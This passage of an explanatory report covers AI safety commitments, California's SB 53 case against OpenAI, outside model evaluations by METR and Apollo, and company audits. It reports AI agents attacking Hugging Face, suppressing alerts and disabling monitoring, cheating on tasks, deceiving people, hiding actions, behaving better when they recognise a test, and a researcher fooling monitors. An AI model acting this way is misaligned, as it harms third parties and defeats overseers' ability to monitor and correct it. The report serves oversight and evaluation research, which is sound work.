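Before these laws existed, companies made promises to governments that nobody could enforce. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

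A zero here means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. The company may still have protected its models, since firms have good reasons to say little about security. The study is better evidence that the public could not check the commitments than that companies broke them. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make public promises also disclose how they are meeting them, in a form that others can verify.

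The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers led from Stanford, gives developers up to 100 points for disclosing information about matters such as their training data, computing power, and the use of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index is not designed to measure safety, and its ranking has little to do with danger, since IBM's models are far from the most capable. Companies could also earn points for false statements, because the researchers cannot inspect their systems.

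The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to assessing safety itself. A panel of outside experts grades companies on subjects such as risk assessment, current harms and planning for much more powerful systems, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI at least as capable as people. The experts judge the quality of a company's plans, so a company that discloses a bad plan can lose marks for it. But they depend on what companies disclose, so they can have trouble distinguishing a company that has done nothing from one that hasn't reported its work.

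A high score on any of these assessments mostly shows that a company discloses a lot. OpenAI came first in the White House study and shared the top grade in the safety index, and months later its agents attacked Hugging Face. The scores were based on documents, and the failure happened in a testing environment that outsiders couldn't see, so the attack doesn't make the scores wrong. Low scores are more useful, because if a company has published no plan for a serious risk, outsiders can't hold it to one, whatever it does in private.

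### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

SB 53 makes it possible to check more directly, by reading a company's framework and looking for what it promised. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, did this with OpenAI and in September 2026 accused it of breaking the law at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026).

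In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four risks (hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control), assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and take precautions that match the tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but none of the three system cards mentions the tiers.

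OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. This is a fair answer for hacking, where OpenAI published an assessment and gave Astra its highest rating, although on a different scale. But the answer is poor for loss of control, because the older framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project.

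SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carries out under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI would therefore have a weak defense if it replied that it had promised to assign tiers but had never promised to publish them. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the May document, it should have published a summary, and if it did not assess the model, it seems to have broken its own framework. Only a court could settle the matter, but the accusation looks strong, and the Midas Project could make it without any inside information. Three violations could cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

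### Enforcement so far

No company appears to have been fined yet under SB 53 or the European rules. California has taken action against OpenAI, but mainly under older laws. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

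International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems, including Australian government websites. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

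That is far below SB 53's maximum, but the older laws have advantages. SB 53 provides only for fines, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. SB 53's ban on false statements also covers only catastrophic risk and the company's framework, and it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The unfair competition law doesn't require the state to connect a misleading statement to a possible catastrophe.

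OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

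The suit has already shown that the state learned little through routine reporting. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, by its own count. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, even an attorney general with a subpoena could not readily get the full record.

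Some of those incidents may have been reportable. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That is much closer to SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers than the Medicare case is. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are confidential.

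Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, so they have also turned to the unfair competition law. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Australian health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and vote data that an agent took from behind a paywall in Georgia. It relies heavily on news reports for these events. Bonta's office is also short of information and has asked anyone with information relevant to its case to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

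## How does an outside evaluation of a model proceed, and what limits it?

California's attorney general and the advocacy groups are building their cases largely from documents and news reports. An outside evaluator can produce new evidence by running the model, but before release the company decides which version the evaluator can test, for how long and on what terms.

### From the contract to the published result

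The evaluator and the company start by agreeing on a question, such as whether the model could carry out AI research without supervision. The question determines what access the evaluator needs, and sometimes reviewing the company's tests makes more sense than running new ones. For example, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. It did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods, because few organisations outside the largest labs have the infrastructure to repeat the experiment. OpenAI adopted some of the reviewers' recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

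The contract also settles what the evaluator may publish. OpenAI has released excerpts from its agreements, which treat an unreleased model's outputs, and any work the evaluator produces using the model, as confidential. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on publicly released versions. A researcher could therefore need permission to report a result before launch but not after.

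The evaluator then receives one or more checkpoints, usually through an API, which lets its software send requests to a model on the company's servers. Most of the tasks already exist by this point, because they take a long time to build. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can score. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could. It defines the length of each task as the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, an average that a few very slow attempts do not distort much.

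Elicitation comes next. A language model can't open a file or run a program on its own, so evaluators connect it to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Skipping this step will make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is.

METR then runs the model on the full suite, six times per task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory this takes a day, but the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair. Afterwards METR checks whether the model had enough computing budget to finish and whether it cheated, meaning it exploited a flaw in the test environment or used a method the task forbids. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The whole process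 takes at least one to two weeks.

Checking for cheating takes effort because cheating is common. METR studied four companies' internal models and found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at a sufficiently hard version of one programming task. Evaluators also read the chain of thought, if they have it, for signs that the model recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

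Finally, the company reviews the draft. It usually summarises the findings in its system card, and the evaluator may publish a longer report.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its scaffold, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices.

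METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this measure in 2025, and the paper defines it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's results, with longer tasks having a lower chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

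Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h were two hours and β were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times come from people new to the task, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90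 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated attempts to cheat | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
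| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These estimates differ because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. The curve drops below 50% within the suite's range of task lengths if METR counts cheating on those tasks as failure, but if it counts cheating as success, the curve stays so high that METR has to extrapolate to tasks far longer than any it ran. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the tasks as taking humans from a few minutes to an entire day, whereas the 270-hour estimate equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this suite.

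Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Very different curves fit the remaining results, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks. METR's estimates can be imprecise even without this problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

There is no clearly right way to score attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures shows what the model achieved within the rules, but the model might also have been able to do those tasks honestly. If they count as successes, the score measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring program, which is a different ability from doing the task. METR says the wording of its instructions and prompts may affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result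 for the same model. Transformer notes that the 11.3-hour estimate put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR based these judgements on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it is less independent than it may look because OpenAI supplied the scores. The trend can only indicate what to expect of a typical new model, so it is not much help if this one is unusual.

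METR was also somewhat reassured because the model had cheated and concealed its actions fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed some of these incidents and told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to evade detection. METR thought a traditional evaluation before release could not distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour, since that requires deep access to internal systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month, so the company could not reliably prevent misbehaviour even if it was good at noticing it.

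OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR's informal understanding was that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

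METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should raise the point at which the suite stops giving reliable estimates. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to judge the results, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement than automated pass-or-fail scoring.

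### What a clean result shows

A time horizon measures what a model can do about half the time, but safety often depends on what it does very rarely. An evaluator can run hundreds of tests for such rare behavior, see nothing wrong, and still have learned little.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something dangerous on each run, and an evaluator runs it 300 times. If the runs are independent, the chance that the dangerous behavior never appears is 0.999^300, or about 74%. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

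An evaluator can use the same arithmetic to interpret a clean result. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest rate that the result does not rule out with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the evaluator can say that the model fails less than about 1% of the time, but that bound is ten times the true rate in this example. Anthropic's figure for how often it caught Mythos 5.1 working around controls was under 0.01%, and an outsider would need about 30,000 clean runs to support a claim that strong.

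METR's six runs per task are enough for its purpose because it combines results across the whole suite, but they provide much less information about any single task. Six runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% (the 3/n rule would give 50%, but it is too rough for such small numbers). METR cites a similar problem to explain why it does not publish a 99% time horizon. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. A few broken tasks could also change the result considerably.

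At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a company that ran the model a million times could expect about 1,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Repeating one prompt 3,000 times gives a good estimate of the failure rate for that prompt but little information about others, and an attacker will search for the prompts on which the model does worst. More runs also don't help if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test.

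In tests for dangerous abilities, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Completing a dangerous task once shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails every time may be incapable, refusing, deliberately underperforming, or working with a poor scaffold. The evaluator needs more than the model's answers to tell these explanations apart.

### What each level of access allows

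*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access by how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what else the company tells them, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and read what it writes, sometimes including its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can see and change its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) and choose exactly what further training rewards.

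Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, and the option to switch filters off | Basic facts about training topics, the company's test results, and details of its safeguards | Whether the model has obvious vulnerabilities; basic assurance only |
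| AL2 | Grey-box, including further training and word probabilities | Also the company's test methods and settings | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well its safeguards resist pressure |
| AL3 | White-box, including activations and direct access to filters | Also full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of training data | The most accurate estimate of risk, including abilities the model hides, and whether the company reported its results correctly |

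The paper recommends at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3. On this scale, METR's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol was about AL1.

Deeper access can partly make up for a small number of runs. With access to the model's word probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer, even if it never gives that answer in the test. This works best for short answers. An agent that takes hundreds of actions can go wrong in too many ways to calculate the probability of each, so the evaluator still has to run it many times.

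The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term in detail. It refers to best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match their levels of access to these three standards. This is their own unofficial interpretation, and they accept that others may disagree about which level a situation requires. In the United States, companies still decide what access to give organisations like METR, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

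Companies have real reasons to limit access. An outsider who can see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and activations could reveal more. An evaluator who learned where the safety filters were weak could leak the details, and a malicious one could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be preparing for a launch.

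Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators examine it through a restricted connection, or have them work on site. It can limit each evaluator to the material they need, close their accounts automatically when the evaluation ends, record what they do, and appoint one person as their contact. Banks and drug companies already admit inspectors under rules like these.

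Security seems to be a strong reason not to hand over a copy of the model, but a fairly weak reason to refuse AL2, since companies have already provided most of its elements at one time or another. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed model with white-box access as of January 2026, although they relied on public information and may have missed some. Even when evaluators have very deep access, the public may not see the evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

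### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that black-box access is no longer enough to test a model properly for deception. According to its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and then behave differently in real use.

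Apollo has some direct evidence that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being evaluated. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the 24.2% rate is a fair guide to real use, an evaluator who relied on the 13.2% figure would have underestimated the rate of covert actions by nearly half. The experiment required more than ordinary black-box access, because the researchers had to rewrite the model's reasoning as it worked.

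Reading the chain of thought reveals that a model suspects it is being tested only if the model writes this down. In the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in what the model wrote. With a newer technique that translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model never mentioned it. These methods are new and the figures may not be comparable, but they all suggest that the chain of thought leaves out much of the model's awareness.

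Anthropic also used steering, which changes a model's activations, to suppress the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased. This increase is good evidence that the original tests were too favourable, although some of it could come from other effects of steering.

Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it. At a minimum, Apollo wants them to receive the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and the activations. If a company uses steering in its own safety tests, it should let outside evaluators do the same.

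Apollo carries out evaluations of this kind, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but its argument is based partly on what the companies found about their own models. Equal access is probably its most practical proposal. A company that has already used steering on a model has built the tool and accepted that ordinary tests were not enough, so it could hardly argue that the tool was unnecessary. It would still have to make the tool safe for outsiders to use.

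### How long evaluators get

The EU's Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Companies have usually given evaluators much less time, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled from system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked the results, so individual entries may contain errors.

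| Model | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | A one-week window |
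| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, a period with only six weekdays. GPT-5 came closest to the Code's standard. METR received its first checkpoint of that model on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, and shared preliminary results on 1 August. The list includes only cases where someone disclosed the length of access, so it may not be typical of the industry, and an evaluator with a week's access may not have spent the whole week testing.

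METR needs more than three working days to run and check tasks it has already built. In one to three weeks, Charnock and colleagues write, evaluators can use existing tests and find obvious vulnerabilities, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. This seriously limits an evaluation when a new model behaves in a way the existing tests weren't designed to detect. Apollo received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before its release, and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Declining was more useful to readers than a weak reassurance would have been, but it didn't stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

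Giving an evaluator more time can delay the launch, and it can also make the results less relevant to the released model. A company keeps changing a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts a month early may test a different version from the one the public gets. The company could freeze the model for a month, but that would put it at a disadvantage in a close race. A less disruptive option would be for the evaluator to start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version. This would be quick because the evaluator would have already built and debugged the tests.

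### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also wait until a model is public and test it without asking the company. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three such evaluations from 2025, covering models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. These developers let people download their models, so researchers can examine the activations and retrain them however they like. This is deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic normally gives the evaluators it invites.

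Uninvited researchers have the same access to a closed model as any customer. Filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent researchers from running enough tests to get a statistically meaningful result. A flaw may also have begun causing harm by the time someone finds it. But these researchers choose their own questions and have not signed an agreement giving the company control over what they publish.

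The legal position of outside researchers is uncertain. A company's terms of use typically forbid customers from trying to get past its safeguards, but researchers often have to try in order to find out whether the safeguards work. The company could then close a researcher's account or, in principle, sue. In the United States, researchers may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under that act for good-faith security research. But the department can change this policy, and the policy does not prevent a company from suing. It also may not cover tests for bias or dangerous knowledge, which are not security flaws in the usual sense.

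*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies make two promises to outside researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend researchers' accounts for that research. The technical promise matters because a company can suspend an account in seconds and may do so automatically, while a lawsuit is slow and attracts publicity.

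The main difficulty is that a researcher testing a safeguard and an attacker trying to defeat it may send the same prompts. If companies exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a company could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a fair and transparent appeal. Vetting is safer for the company but could exclude people without an institutional affiliation. Appeals are open to more people, but a researcher may lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

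The EU's Code includes a limited safe harbour. Companies that sign it agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. Charnock and colleagues note that this access covers the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' chains of thought. The companies also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. Each company selects the evaluators under criteria it publishes, so the promise does not protect a researcher it has turned down.

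## What does it take to audit a company rather than a model?

A good evaluation of one model can miss most of the danger inside the company that built it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that only about 5% of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had evaluated a month before the attack. Nearly all the rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. Even the GPT-5.6 Sol agents differed from the public product, because OpenAI had switched off their cybersecurity filters for a test. METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

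A test just before release also comes too late for some risks. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. No test of a model can show whether managers ignored a warning or staff followed the release procedure.

### What auditors would examine

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. Auditors who make this error may be right about the model they tested and wrong about the company's overall risk. The paper describes four ways this can happen, and the Hugging Face attack illustrates three of them.

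Auditors may examine the most visible model while the company runs a riskier one internally, as OpenAI did. They may test the right model with the wrong settings, since a company can change a model's filters, tools or instructions without changing the model. They may also find each component safe but miss what happens when the company combines them. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate. METR thinks they reached milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

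The remaining error concerns security, since a company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed. A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the company's filters, so a favourable report on those filters would give little assurance. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If auditors know how much the company has and cannot account for all of it, the company may be hiding a training run or may not understand its own operations. To examine governance, auditors would read incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, and interview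 staff. This would also help them judge how far to trust the company's other statements.

The proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. They would leave out broader social effects, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. For each risk, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

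An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to expire when any of them stops being true. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, repeat the review after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change constantly.

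### How much confidence an audit justifies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are the paper's own and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a justified conclusion | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | The company's statements may be false, and its other models may be more dangerous | $300,000 to $600,000 |
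| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across teams | The auditors repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems may exist where the auditors took no samples; the company may be hiding a training run | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company may have tampered with the monitoring in a very sophisticated way | Several million dollars a year |
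| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | The company kept to agreed limits, even assuming that it tried to cheat | The company may have used a method of evasion that nobody anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. For example, Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro for weapons risks relied mainly on tests of an earlier version. AAL-1 auditors could test the final version but would largely have to accept Google's account of its own work. At AAL-2, they could repeat a sample of Google's tests, check whether it had selected favourable results, and confirm that the audited model was the one it released. They could also use decision records and interviews to help explain why Google revised its danger threshold between models.

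Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-3 relaxes that assumption and AAL-4 relaxes it further, so both require much more access. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China, because neither government would trust what the other's companies said.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year, given some investment. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. Some of the necessary technology, such as reliable cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, is not ready for use at this scale.

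Money seems unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels, since even a $1 million audit would be a small expense for a leading developer. Brundage and colleagues worry more about the shortage of qualified auditors, the weak incentives for companies to take part, and the risk that audits will become box-ticking. A company that pays for a thorough audit may also fall behind less careful competitors that skip one.

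Auditors also need a standard to audit against. A company that promises little in its framework can easily pass an audit of whether it kept its promises. The paper acknowledges that auditing cannot work without meaningful standards and strong reasons to comply with them.

Readers may also expect too much of an audit. This has long been a problem in financial auditing, where the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim much less. Assurance levels should help if people read them, but headline writers are likely to report only that a company passed.

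### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried assessing companies instead of individual models in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

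METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about all four companies and sent them a draft a week before publication on 19 May. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it. METR had less freedom a month later with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post.

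METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised its evidence around whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to do so.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

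The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's chain of thought.

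METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face attack came less than two months after publication. It fits METR's description of motive quite well, because the agents overstepped in trying to pass a test and showed no sign of a longer-term plan.

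The conclusion about monitoring relied partly on the companies' statements to METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the reasoning might look reassuring without revealing what the model was doing. An auditor at AAL-2 or above would want to see training records that confirmed the companies' statements.

The pilot also had weaknesses as a way to hold companies accountable, which METR openly acknowledged. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.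 Readers therefore learn that monitoring varied in quality but get little help working out which company should improve.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face investigation covered one company and one event in much greater detail. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked together at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

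OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to their main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said even its own researchers could not access. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any data they wanted.

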